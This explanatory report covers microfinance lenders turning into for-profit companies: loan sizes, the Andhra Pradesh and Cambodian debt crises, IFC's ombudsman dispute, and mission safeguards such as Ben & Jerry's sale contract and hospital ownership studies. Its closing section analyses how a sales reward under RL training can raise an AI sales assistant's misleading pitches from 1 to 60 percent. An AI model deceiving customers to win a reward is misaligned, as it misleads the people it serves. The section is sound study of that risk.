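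Other researchers have tried to match each converted lender with a similar one that did not convert. D'Espallier and colleagues report that two such studies, one of 25 pairs and one of 68, both found more borrowers and larger loans after conversion. D'Espallier and colleagues distrust matching because two nonprofits can look alike in the data even if only one has managers who want to become bankers. That ambition might have led to larger loans even if the lender had not converted.

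The studies' agreement on larger loans is also weaker evidence because several of them use the same database and probably many of the same converted lenders. A rule that forced every lender above a certain size to convert would give much better evidence, since researchers could compare lenders just above the limit with those just below it. None of the four studies was able to use such a rule.

Findings on whether conversion raises returns also appear to conflict because they use different measures. Suppose a nonprofit has $100 of assets, half of them funded by borrowing, and earns $4. Its return on assets is 4 percent, and its return on equity is 8 percent. After converting, it borrows $80 for every $100 of assets and earns $3 on them. Its return on assets falls to 3 percent, but its return on equity rises to 15 percent. The 2026 paper found no clear gain in return on assets and did not test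 return on equity, the figure that matters most to shareholders.

D'Espallier and colleagues found that return on assets was 3.7 percentage points lower than predicted after lenders became companies. Return on equity was also lower than predicted for the first few years, then 16 to 32 points higher from the fifth year to the seventh. This later gain is uncertain, because in almost every alternative version of their model, return on equity was lower over the seven years as a whole. If the gain is real, it would explain why investors want to convert lenders that don't become more profitable by other measures.

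The studies also rely heavily on average loan size, which cannot distinguish new, richer clients from old ones who borrow more.

### What borrowers gained and lost

The clearest benefit is the lower price of loans. A fall of 3.9 percentage points saves someone who owes $500 for a year about $20. D'Espallier and colleagues suggest several reasons, including lower costs, tougher competition in new markets and regulators who stop lenders from adding hidden fees. They also cite a study in which a legal ceiling cut the rates of 182 lenders in Bangladesh from about 36 to 27 percent.

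The drop in average yield may overstate how much poor borrowers gained. Suppose a lender makes only small loans, at 40 percent interest, and then moves half its money into large loans at 25 percent. Its yield falls to 32.5 percent, even though neither rate has changed. Converted lenders made larger loans, so this shift probably accounts for part of the decline. D'Espallier and colleagues could not tell whether old or new clients benefited more.

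Savings accounts may matter as much as cheaper loans. In most countries a nonprofit lender cannot legally take deposits, so becoming a company is often the only way to offer accounts. People with very low incomes want somewhere safe to keep money, and savings can help a family get through an illness or a bad harvest without new debt. The average number of depositors at converted lenders grew more than sixfold. But clients get this benefit only if the company uses its license to take deposits. Compartamos had been a bank for ten months when its owners sold their shares, and it had not yet taken any.

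Larger loans can also benefit customers. Roy Mersland, one of D'Espallier's coauthors, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that a converted lender may finally have enough money to lend its existing customers what they need. Converted lenders also had steadier borrowing costs from year to year, and most covered their operating costs, which makes them less likely to close when a donor stops giving.

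However, at least half of the converted lenders no longer received any donations or cheap loans, so they had less outside help with serving expensive clients. They also became more formal. Mersland explained that a bank may need a tax card, a marriage certificate or basic accounts from each customer, and often has to turn away people who can't provide them. Applications can take longer, and some customers feel out of place. Marc Labie, a professor of business at the University of Mons, saw "a real risk of leaving some types of clients behind."

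Mersland thinks nonprofits must choose between converting to grow and staying small while making a real difference to the clients they have. On balance, he thinks conversion is good for the clients a bank can serve. The people the bank can no longer serve do not appear in its records, and none of the four studies counted them.

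## Lending crises in India and Cambodia and the outside checks on lenders

A lender can also keep serving the poor but harm them by lending them more than they can repay. Average loan size may not reveal this, because a household can have several loans at once. In India in 2010, and in Cambodia over the past decade, poor households took on so much debt that outsiders tried to intervene.

### How pressure to grow turns into debt

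Investors who pay a high price for shares in a lender usually expect it to keep growing, so its managers open branches and give each loan officer a quota of new borrowers. An officer can often fill the quota fastest where other lenders already work, because people there are used to borrowing and have a record of repaying. Households there then end up with loans from several lenders.

Suppose a family earns $100 a month and can spare $30 of it. It borrows $200 and repays $20 a month. It then takes the same loan from three more lenders. Its payments rise to $80 a month, $50 more than it can spare, and it covers the difference from its newest loan. Each lender sees a poor family with a small loan and a perfect repayment record. The average loan is still $200, although the family has borrowed $800.

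This lasts only while somebody keeps lending. When one lender refuses a new loan, the family falls behind on all four. An officer whose pay depends on repayments then has a reason to press the family to sell something or borrow from a moneylender. In the Pakistani experiment, a modest bonus for loans and prompt repayment damaged village groups even though borrowers were not in crisis.

### Andhra Pradesh, from stock sale to shutdown

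SKS Microfinance, one of the converted nonprofits in the study by D'Espallier and colleagues, was the market leader in India. Its shareholders included a hedge fund and the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. According to MicroCapital, SKS had about 6.6 million borrowers and a return on equity of 22.4 percent in 2010. In July of that year, three years after the Compartamos sale, SKS raised about $350 million on the stock market. The University of Chicago Magazine reported that its founder, Vikram Akula, made about $10 million from selling shares. Akula had argued that a for-profit lender could help both its investors and its borrowers.

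Five of India's largest microfinance lenders worked in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. They competed with a large government-backed program of self-help groups, whose members could borrow from banks. CGAP's *Andhra Pradesh 2010* (2010) describes how credit spread rapidly across the state and lenders outgrew their internal controls. Many people borrowed from both systems. MicroSave's *The Andhra Pradesh Crisis: Clients' Perspective* (2011) found that group members liked the private lenders because these lenders offered larger sums quickly.

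There had been warnings. *The Andhra Pradesh Crisis: Three Dress Rehearsals* (2010) recounts earlier clashes, including one in which a district official closed 50 lenders' offices. Less than a year before the crisis, the analyst Daniel Rozas wrote about a possible bubble in South India. In a passage that Microfinance Focus (2010) reprinted, he argued that nobody could predict what would set off mass defaults, but that "one can control how much fuel that spark can ignite."

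In late 2010, more than 200 poor people in debt killed themselves, according to press reports that the state government compiled. The government blamed lenders for excessive debts and relentless collection, and the lenders denied it. In 2012 the Associated Press published internal documents and interviews about SKS. NDTV's *SKS employees abetted farmer suicides, finds investigation* reported that an inquiry SKS had commissioned linked its employees to at least seven of the deaths. A second inquiry, by an industry group, linked SKS to two, according to PRI (2012).

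SKS called the allegations "baseless." In a statement carried by MicroCapital, it said that its board had not authorized any private investigation and that it had been cleared in 14 of 15 cases, with one pending. The state said it would press ahead with 76 criminal cases against lenders' employees, according to Global News' *Indian state pushes microfinance prosecutions after revelations of lender links to suicides*. Newsday noted, however, that there had been no convictions.

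The total of 200 cannot show how many deaths lenders contributed to, since millions of people in the state had loans. The findings about particular employees are better evidence. The Center for Global Development's *An Object Lesson in Corporate Crisis Management* (2012) quotes Rozas, who had little doubt that lenders' staff had severely harassed some borrowers and may have contributed to suicides, though in far fewer cases than the government alleged.

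On October 15, 2010, the state government issued an emergency law, accusing the lenders of charging extortionate interest, collecting debts by coercion and exploiting the self-help groups. Lenders had to register with local officials, who would monitor complaints. The restrictions halted their business in the state. Nearly every borrower stopped repaying, including many who had valued the loans. *Microfinance in India* (2011), which is strongly critical of the law, reports that new lending in the state fell from $1.13 billion to $1.9 million.

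The government also had its own interests, since the private lenders competed with its self-help groups and indebted villagers were voters. Those interests may help explain why it chose such a drastic remedy, though they do not make the complaints about collection false.

### What the shutdown cost workers elsewhere

Breza and Kinnan (2018), in *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit*, studied what happened when the credit disappeared, looking only at districts outside Andhra Pradesh, where borrowers kept repaying. Lenders with a lot of money in the state lost it and had to reduce lending everywhere. Microfinance lending across India fell by about a fifth, or more than $1 billion, in a year.

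The method compares districts whose lenders had different shares of their loans in Andhra Pradesh. For example, two districts might have had the same amount of microfinance in 2010, but the lenders in one had 40 percent of their loans in Andhra Pradesh while the lenders in the other had none. Lending would then drop in the first district for reasons unrelated to its own economy, so a later difference between the two would probably come from the loss of credit. Breza and Kinnan made this kind of comparison using records from 25 for-profit lenders and national household surveys from 2008 to 2012.

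In the districts that lost more credit, casual workers' daily wages fell, as did households' wage earnings and spending. People who had never borrowed could therefore lose income. Wages fell about twice as much outside farming as within it. This fits a fall in local demand, because a village barber depends more on local customers than a farmer who sells grain does. Businesses invested less, and fewer households employed anyone. Breza and Kinnan estimate a multiplier of about 2.9, meaning roughly that each rupee of lost credit reduced spending by 2.9 rupees, as one person's cutback became another's lost income. They found no such effects in large cities.

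These losses may be consistent with the small average gains to borrowers in the randomized trials, because a trial that compares people with and without a loan offer misses a change in wages that affects both groups. Trials also often measure spending 18 months or more after the loan, when borrowers have already spent the money. Breza and Kinnan also could not rule out that losing credit a household had planned on does more harm than gaining it does good.

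Their study measures the harm the shutdown caused, not the harm it may have prevented. Without the law, debts in Andhra Pradesh might have kept growing and led to a worse collapse later. The study does show that a government can stop abusive lending in a way that hurts poor people who had no part in it.

### India's national rules and the contraction since 2024

The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, now regulates microfinance nationally, and its rules directly address the case of the family with four loans. *India's 10 Million Microfinance Exits Test the Credit Boom* (Gupta, 2026) describes the bank's 2022 rules, which define microfinance as any loan without collateral to a household earning up to 300,000 rupees a year. Monthly repayments on all the household's loans may not exceed half its monthly income, so a household at the top of the range, with 25,000 rupees a month,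 can owe at most 12,500 a month in total. A borrower may also have no more than three lenders at a time, according to Business Standard's *MFIs may have to grin & bear for some time* (2026).

These rules did not prevent another downturn. Microfinance credit shrank for seven quarters, from April 2024 to the end of 2025, and grew again in early 2026. More than 10 million borrowers left in the nine months for which the Reserve Bank has published recent counts.

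Gupta makes a good case that this is healthy. By March 2026, only 9.7 percent of borrowers had loans from three or more lenders. At specialized and other nonbank lenders, the share of loans between 31 and 180 days late fell from 4.4 to 1.8 percent in six months. But some of that drop may come from loans passing the 180-day mark and no longer being counted in that range. Business Standard reports that the share of loans more than 180 days late rose by 4.4 percentage points in a year, to 17.4 percent.

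No official data show whether the departing borrowers paid off their debts, pawned gold, turned to lending apps or went back to moneylenders.

Average loan size is again hard to interpret. It rose 15 percent in the year to June 2026, to 62,962 rupees, while the number of borrowers fell 15 percent. One reason is that lenders are abandoning the smallest loans, which looks like mission drift. The limit of three lenders per borrower also raises the average, because borrowers now want more from each lender. A family that replaces four loans of 30,000 rupees with three of 40,000 increases the average size of its loans by a third but owes the same total.

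### Cambodia's warning and the $90 million loan

Cambodia's main microfinance lenders also began as nonprofits, in the 1990s, and six of them are now among the country's ten largest banking institutions. International funders owned 87 percent of the shares in the 15 largest microfinance lenders by 2012 and had sold nearly all of them to commercial investors by 2023. These figures come from the *Compliance Investigation Report Regarding IFC's Exposure to Financial Institutions in Cambodia* (2025) by the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO). CAO investigates complaints about investments by IFC, the World Bank arm that also backed Compartamos.

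The average microfinance loan in Cambodia grew from $409 in 2006 to $4,578 in 2023, or from 67 to 188 percent of national output per person. Some of this growth probably reflects a move to richer customers, and the later figure may include loans to small businesses. But lenders also made bigger loans to poor families because those families owned land. Loan officers often based the size of a loan on the land's value rather than the family's income. When they did look at income, they commonly counted the whole household's earnings but not all of its debts.

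Debts also grew through refinancing, in which a lender replaces a loan with a larger one before the borrower has paid it off. Half of the loans lenders made in 2017 refinanced earlier ones. In a 2023 industry survey, 24 percent of households were spending more than 70 percent of their monthly income on repayments.

The industry had heard about the danger long before. In July 2016, lenders and investors met for a day to discuss excessive debt, and analysts, including economists from the International Monetary Fund, told them that growth had to slow. That same month, IFC arranged a $90 million loan for PRASAC, the largest and fastest-growing of the leading microfinance lenders. *Is the World Bank to Blame for the Cambodian Microfinance Crisis?* (Rozas, 2026) describes these events. Rozas, the analyst who had warned about South India, was directly involved in several of them.

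IFC's *Management Report in Relation to the CAO Compliance Investigation Report* (2026) gives IFC's reasons for staying. IFC knew about the problems but considered microfinance essential for people on low incomes, and it wanted to raise standards by working with responsible lenders. It had already helped set up a national credit bureau. IFC also says it worked on the industry's December 2016 lending guidelines, which restricted multiple loans and risky refinancing, although CAO notes that IFC did not endorse them at first.

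In 2017 the Cambodian government capped microfinance interest at 18 percent a year and barred local officials from helping lenders sell loans or collect debts. The cap may have worsened the problem of outsized loans, because interest at that rate may not cover the cost of making a small loan. Loans of $500 or less fell from 44 percent of the total in 2016 to 17 percent in 2019. IFC lists the cap among the causes of larger loans, along with competition and rising land prices.

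### The ombudsman's findings and IFC's reply

In February 2022, two Cambodian human rights groups complained to CAO on behalf of borrowers from six lenders. Those lenders held about 75 percent of the country's microloans, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. CAO investigated the cases of 18 borrowers. Fifteen said they had lost income after selling farmland or other assets to repay. Ten had taken children out of school, and all of those children had gone to work. Seventeen said that lenders' staff had threatened them, for instance with the police or the loss of their homes.

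The 18 people who chose to complain are not a representative sample of the 1.47 million borrowers, and CAO did not claim to judge the whole industry. But CAO also read the lenders' internal documents. Some training materials included instructions for staff to put psychological pressure on late payers and urge them to sell land. Five of the six lenders had policies of seeking local officials' help with collection, despite the 2017 order. IFC and one lender argue that officials may legally mediate such disputes. Only three of the lenders considered staff conduct when setting bonuses.

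Estimates of how often staff coerced borrowers are low. A study for the German government found abusive collection in under 1 percent of cases, and 2 percent of the 2,939 clients in a 2024 survey said they had felt pressure to sell an asset. If that survey is representative, 2 percent is still about 29,000 people. Families could also sell their land out of fear without anyone telling them to, because many borrowers wrongly believed that a lender could take it without going to court.

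IFC accepts that the harms were serious but argues that no single loan can be blamed, because the borrowers had taken loans over many years from several lenders, some with no connection to IFC. It adds that drought, floods and the pandemic had also cut their incomes, and that no lender had seized land from any of the 18. In 2025, four of the six lenders earned "gold" certificates for protecting clients, but some of the borrowing began in 2007.

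CAO and IFC disagree mainly about which rules apply to harm suffered by borrowers. CAO found that IFC had broken its own sustainability policy, which commits it to do no harm and to keep the burdens of development from falling disproportionately on the poor. In CAO's view, nothing in the policy excludes borrowers. IFC says the policy covers only the effects of what a borrower does with the money. Under this reading, if a loan pays for a cassava field, the policy protects the field's workers and neighbors but not the farmer who took out the loan. IFC deals with risks to borrowers under separate client-protection principles, as most large development banks do.

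The policy's wording gives IFC's reading some support, since it defines social impacts as effects on "surrounding community and workers." But under either reading, IFC had promised to look after borrowers, and IFC and CAO also disagree about whether it did. IFC says it checks sample loan files before investing and visits lenders every year. CAO found that IFC reviewed lenders' written policies without verifying that staff followed them, and did not monitor client protection after investing. In its reply, IFC partly concedes the point, saying that the investigation confirmed the need for stronger monitoring.

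On June 23, 2026, IFC's board sided with management. In a statement published the next day (IFC, 2026), the board acknowledged harm to the 18 borrowers but recognized "no policy noncompliance." It approved a special plan under which a local facilitator will help the borrowers seek easier loan terms and CAO will monitor the result. IFC will also support a financial ombudsman in Cambodia and better certification for about 65,000 credit officers.

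The Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board's Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) criticized the board's decision as unprecedented and said it freed IFC from any duty to draw up a plan to remedy the harm its investments had caused. Human Rights Watch (2026) described the plan for the 18 as support for using complaint procedures that already exist. Some borrowers had told CAO that lenders intimidated them through the lenders' own complaint procedures. But Cambodia now has an independent complaints center, which IFC helped create. It received 276 complaints in the first nine months of 2025 and resolved 81 percent of them.

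The published report may also understate what the investigators found. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2026) reviewed an earlier draft that described the lenders' problems in far more detail.

In July 2026 the board suspended CAO's other cases about protecting microfinance borrowers and told it to take no new ones while the policy is under discussion, according to FinDev Gateway's *Joint Statement Responds to IFC Board Decisions on Cambodia Microfinance*. CAO had accepted nine more such complaints about the same investments. The World Bank also plans to merge CAO with its two other complaint bodies. The Bank says the merger will make complaining simpler, but Accountability Counsel's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report* (2026) reports fears that it will weaken oversight of IFC.

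### What each check could see and compel

| Outside check | What it could see | When it acted | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent analysts | Growth in lending and debt | Before both crises | Nothing |
| Government of Andhra Pradesh | Complaints and reported deaths | After the deaths | A halt to lending |
| Reserve Bank of India's 2022 rules | A household's income and recorded debts | Before each loan | A limit on total repayments |
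| Cambodian government | Interest rates and the conduct of local officials | 2017, eight years after the first warning | A rate cap and a ban on officials' help |
| IFC as an investor | Lenders' policies, accounts and loan files | Before and during each investment | Whatever its contracts required |
| IFC's ombudsman | Borrowers' accounts and lenders' internal documents | Over three and a half years after the complaint | Nothing without the board |

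The analysts saw the danger early from ordinary lending data, but lenders could ignore them. CAO learned the most about how staff treated borrowers, but this took years. By the time it reported, most of the 18 had already sold land. Its findings then went to the board of the organization it had investigated.

IFC was the only one of these bodies that had both early information and a contract with the lenders. Some of its agreements required lenders to protect their clients, but CAO found that these agreements did not require lenders to report whether they had done so. IFC also wanted the lenders to reach more people, so it had its own reason to welcome growth. An investor can therefore share a lender's social mission, know the risks and still finance the growth that causes them.

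A legal restriction works only if someone enforces it. Cambodian lenders kept involving local officials after the practice was banned in 2017. The law in Andhra Pradesh, by contrast, took effect at once because borrowers enforced it themselves by refusing to pay.

India's limit on repayments comes closest to measuring the harm, since it counts what a whole household owes and applies before the lender makes the loan. But lenders can only count the debts they know about. In 2018, the latest year with official figures, 34 percent of rural households' cash debt came from moneylenders, relatives and other informal sources. A family that owes a moneylender half its income can still look debt-free to a lender that relies on credit records.

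## Arrangements meant to protect a mission from commercial pressure

Outside bodies acted too late to help most of the Indian and Cambodian borrowers, so a lender also needs internal safeguards if it wants to keep its mission. It can choose its staff carefully, make its borrowers its owners, set up a board committee or write the mission into a legal document. Much of the evidence on these safeguards is thin. The most detailed record of a legal safeguard under pressure comes from an ice cream company, and the largest comparisons of different types of owner come from hospitals.

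### Hiring and training

*Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010) compares two pioneering commercial microfinance lenders in Bolivia, BancoSol and Caja Los Andes. BancoSol hired some people with experience in social work and others from banks, and relied on its mission to unite them. The two groups came into conflict in the late 1990s, and many loan officers left. Los Andes mostly hired recent graduates with little work experience and trained them intensively in making and collecting small loans, so its staff had less to fight about. The paper concludes that an organization with both social and commercial goals needs a common identity that balances them, and that hiring and training are the crucial early ways to build one.

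Comparing two lenders can show that a process is possible and how it might work, but not how often it works or which differences between the lenders mattered. BancoSol had grown out of a nonprofit that lent to groups, while Los Andes lent to individuals. The lenders also differed in both hiring and training, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

The comparison is also about conflict among staff, not mission drift. A bank whose employees all follow the same procedures could abandon the poor without an argument, because nobody has a different idea of what the bank is for. A well-trained staff also cannot stop the owners from selling the bank. In 2016 the owners of Los Andes sold it to Banco Mercantil Santa Cruz, a large commercial bank.

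The evidence on training is better, because Khan randomly assigned health workers in Haripur to mission sessions and found that the sessions led them to do more for patients. The failed appeal at the two Philippine banks suggests that such training may not work where bonuses reward conflicting behavior.

### Ownership by borrowers

Borrowers who own their lender have less to fear from high profits, since the money can come back to them as dividends or lower rates. Grameen Bank sells shares to its borrowers, who own most of the bank and elect nine of its directors. Credit cooperatives usually give each member one vote, regardless of how much the member has saved.

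Ownership spread this thinly gives nobody much reason to supervise the managers. If one of a lender's 5 million member-owners spends a month uncovering $1 million of waste, her share of the saving is 20 cents. Most members will therefore leave the work to someone else, and the few who serve on the board depend on the managers for information.

The interests of a cooperative's members can also differ from its mission. People who have not yet joined have no vote, so members can choose bigger loans for themselves over small loans for poorer newcomers. If the members have prospered since joining, the cooperative may shift its lending away from the poor even if it has no outside investors.

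Governments are another threat. In 2011 Bangladesh's central bank removed Muhammad Yunus as Grameen's managing director, on the grounds that he had passed the retirement age of 60. The nine elected directors went to court to reverse the decision and lost. In 2025 an interim government that Yunus led cut the state's stake in the bank from 25 to 10 percent. The second change favored the borrowers, but in both cases the people in power made the decision, rather than the borrowers through their votes.

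### Boards and the people they answer to

A company's board answers to its shareholders. In *The Governance of Social Enterprises* (2014), Alnoor Ebrahim, Julie Battilana and Johanna Mair argued that a hybrid's board has to answer both to its funders and to the people the organization is supposed to help, who usually have much less power.

The risk to the mission depends on who the customers are. A bakery that trains unemployed people sells its bread to others, so its managers can neglect the trainees while sales go well. A microfinance lender's customers are the people it wants to help, so every loan appears to serve both the mission and revenue, and a board can easily mistake growth in lending for growth in benefit. The experience in Cambodia gave lenders' boards and investors reason to recognize this danger.

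Some lenders have a social performance committee, a small group of directors who review data on borrowers' poverty, complaints and reasons for leaving. Such a committee could notice harm to borrowers before it affects profit. But it usually sees only the data managers collect, and the full board can ignore its advice. It would be stronger if it could order its own survey of borrowers or withhold managers' bonuses.

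There is little evidence that these committees change what lenders do, and lenders that set one up probably already cared more about the mission.

### Legal locks

A benefit corporation is a company whose directors have a legal duty to consider people other than its shareholders. In Delaware, where many US companies register, the directors of an ordinary company must usually seek the best price for shareholders when it is sold. Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026) describes the first ruling on how this rule applies to benefit corporations. The court exempted their directors from the rule in a case involving MPower Financing, which lends to international students. These directors should now find it easier to refuse a high bid from a buyer who would drop the mission.

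However, the law does not require them to refuse. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty to balance interests, so a mistreated borrower cannot. If the company has a single owner, the duty has very little effect, because the owner has no reason to sue a company it controls and can replace directors it dislikes.

A company can also issue a special share whose holder may veto certain decisions, such as a sale or a change to the stated mission. Some AI companies have such arrangements. The veto covers only those decisions, so a holder who can block the sale of a lender may be unable to stop it from raising interest rates. The holder also has to be willing to use the veto. Compartamos's social owners, for example, had enough votes to lower its interest rates but did not.

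### Ben & Jerry's and its two owners

A seller can also write protections into the contract of sale. Ben & Jerry's, which Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded in 1978, became known for political campaigns as well as ice cream. The multinational consumer goods company Unilever bought it for $326 million in 2000. The founders hoped that the company would "continue to expand its role in society," according to The Seattle Times' *$326 million persuades Ben & Jerry's to sell out* (2000).

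The contract, filed in court with *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (Cohen, 2022), set up an unusual board of 11. Seven seats went to independent directors who would choose their own successors, and Unilever could name only one director besides the chief executive. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission. It could also block new products, ingredient changes, marketing and uses of the trademark if it reasonably judged they would damage the brand's integrity.

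| Matter | Who had the final say | Who could enforce the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors' seats | The independent directors | Individual directors |
| Social mission and brand integrity | The board | The company |
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting directors | The company |
| Annual business plan | Unilever, if the two sides disagreed | The company |
| Yearly donations | A formula for ten years, then only while Unilever found the foundation acceptable | The company |
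| Social part of top managers' bonuses | The board | Two named people acting together |

Some of these terms resemble what the multitasking model recommends. The two sides were to agree on measures of social performance, which the company would try to raise faster than its sales. A significant part of top managers' bonuses was to depend on social results.

The arrangement held for two decades, and according to Fortune's *They ain't got no soul* (2026), people cited it as a model for buying a company without hollowing it out. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court filing by the owners' opponents, says the board stopped a Vermont plant from closing and resisted cheaper ingredients. It also says Unilever paid the foundation, the company's charitable arm, more than $68 million over 24 years.

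The relationship began to break down in 2021 over Ben & Jerry's decision to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever later sold the brand's rights there, and the independent directors sued. In a December 2022 settlement, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority. The directors sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked statements calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. They later alleged that it had also blocked criticism of President Trump and pushed out a chief executive who cooperated with the board. Unilever denied censoring the company and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

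In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within days, a new nine-year limit on directors' service at Ben & Jerry's disqualified three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. The last independent directors left on January 1, 2026, after they did not certify a new code of conduct, according to CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben & Jerry's board* (2026). Two of the eight directors remained, both with links to Magnum or Unilever.

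Both sides could cite the contract. It required directors to follow Unilever's code of conduct, which gave Magnum some basis for demanding that they certify a new one. But it barred the owner from removing an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors requested it in writing. The former directors argue that Magnum in effect removed them, while Magnum describes the changes as standard governance. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum has also accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct. Mittal is suing both companies for defamation.

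On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth, without needing to decide whether Unilever had censored anyone. The judge found that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The contract made the board responsible for the mission, but only the company could sue if the owner interfered, and the owner chose who ran the company.

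The protection for board seats was stronger because the contract let individual directors enforce it. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and some missed payments. But by the time of the ruling, they had been off the board for almost eight months. Five days later, the company announced three new independent directors, and Cohen says it added them improperly.

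Control of the foundation's funding gave the owner another advantage. Magnum cut off that funding, and the foundation plans to suspend its work on December 31, 2026, unless it wins in court. Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026) notes that the case will probably continue into 2027, so a win may come after the foundation has already suspended its work.

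Some of the mission has survived. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that the new directors have backgrounds in areas such as civil rights and environmental justice. In *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026), chief executive Jochanan Senf says the company still works on refugee support in Britain and wants to measure whether its farmers are better off. Sales rose 9 percent in the first nine months of 2026.

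Cohen raised a narrower complaint in an interview with Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, asking whether the brand would still take stands that not everybody agrees with. An owner risks little by running popular campaigns, so they are weak evidence that the brand would. The old board had a weakness too, since its independent directors chose their own successors and nobody outside the board could vote them out if they misjudged the mission.

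### What happened to patients when hospitals changed owners

Nobody can observe how Ben & Jerry's would have fared under a different owner, but hospitals change hands often enough for researchers to compare many of them, and they keep records of deaths and injuries. The usual method compares changes at hospitals that got a new owner with changes at similar hospitals that did not. If infections rise from 4 to 5 per 1,000 stays at hospitals with new owners and from 4 to 4.2 at the others, the estimated effect of the new ownership is 0.8 more infections per 1,000 stays.

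The closest parallel to a lender's conversion is a hospital becoming for-profit. A 2014 study by Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 US hospitals that converted with similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins improved more at the hospitals that converted. Death rates among older patients and the share of patients who were poor did not clearly change relative to the other hospitals.

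Results look worse when the buyer is a private equity firm, which typically buys a business partly with borrowed money and plans to resell it within a few years. *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans* cites a 25.4 percent increase in falls, infections and other adverse events among Medicare patients at hospitals these firms bought, compared with other hospitals. (Medicare is the US public insurance program for older people.)

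Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, found something close to mission drift in hospitals bought by private equity firms. Jiao compared 66 of these hospitals with 290 similar ones, using records of more than a million births. The share of births covered by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, fell by 12 percent at the acquired hospitals. Medicaid generally pays hospitals less than private insurers do, which makes these patients roughly comparable to a lender's smallest borrowers.

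Nursing homes provide some of the strongest evidence that private equity ownership can increase deaths. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Atul Gupta and colleagues estimated that going to a home owned by private equity raised short-stay patients' risk of death by about 11 percent. They also found declines in nurse staffing. Because sicker people might choose different homes, their estimate relied on patients' tendency to go to a home nearby, since how close patients live to a home has little to do with how ill they are.

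Staffing also seems to matter in hospitals. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* reports that the risk of death within 30 days was 0.48 percentage points higher for surgical patients at for-profit hospitals than at nonprofit ones, and 1.13 points higher for other patients. Differences in staffing accounted for 45 percent of the first gap and 40 percent of the second. The study compares hospitals without following them through a change of owner, so other differences between them may explain some of the gaps.

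A new owner does not always make care worse. Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after private equity firms bought primary care practices, and slightly fewer emergency visits. *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* found that after German hospitals were acquired, the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days fell by 1.24 percentage points, from 12.82 percent. The acquired hospitals also became more likely to run a specialized heart laboratory, so investment may have saved lives.

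These studies suggest that converting to for-profit status does not reliably harm patients, and that the new owner's plans may matter more than the legal form. The results for converted lenders are similarly mixed. A nonprofit choosing a buyer might therefore learn more from how the buyer has treated its earlier acquisitions than from what the buyer promises.

### How good the evidence is for each safeguard

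Training has the strongest evidence, because economists have tested appeals to a mission in randomized experiments, though one succeeded and another failed. Limits on who can own the organization have the next strongest evidence, from studies of hospitals and nursing homes. These studies are large and carefully designed, but their results vary and they come from another industry.

Sale agreements rank third. The evidence comes from a single case, Ben & Jerry's, but its contract and court record show exactly where the protection was weak. The evidence for particular hiring policies is about as limited and comes mainly from the two Bolivian lenders. Borrower ownership has a long history, but there are few comparisons that could separate its effects from those of the people who chose it. Social performance committees, benefit corporation status and special shares come last because the case for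 them still rests mostly on reasoning about how they should work.

Even this ranking may overstate how well the safeguards work, because researchers mostly study organizations that survived. Suppose 100 lenders let borrowers elect their boards, 60 of them fail, and 36 of the 40 survivors still serve the poor. A researcher who studies only the survivors will find that 90 percent kept their mission, although only 36 of the original 100 still serve the poor. Using lawsuits as evidence creates the opposite bias, because a mission board that quietly persuades its owner leaves no court record.

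## What commercial rewards and profit instructions do to language models

A company can give a language model a commercial goal by training it on a reward such as sales or users' approval, or by putting an instruction such as "maximize profitability" at the start of the conversation. Researchers have tried both on models that also had instructions to be truthful or to report risks. With a model, unlike a bank, researchers can repeat the same task with and without the commercial goal.

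### How far a reward can move a model

The penalty for moving away from a model's earlier behavior limits how far a reward can change it. If π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one, training tries to raise

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))],

the average over the trained model's own answers of the reward minus a penalty. The number β sets how strong the penalty is. At the best π, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r − β log(π/π₀) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives a standard result:

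π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β).

Suppose the sales assistant from the earlier example, which earns a reward of 1 per sale, starts out giving a misleading pitch 1 percent of the time and an honest one otherwise. The misleading pitch leads to a sale 60 percent of the time and the honest one 50 percent. Training then multiplies the odds of a misleading pitch by exp(0.1/β).

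| Penalty β | Odds multiplied by | Misleading pitches | Sales per 100 pitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 1.0% | 50.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 50.7 |
| 0.02 | 148 | 60% | 56.0 |

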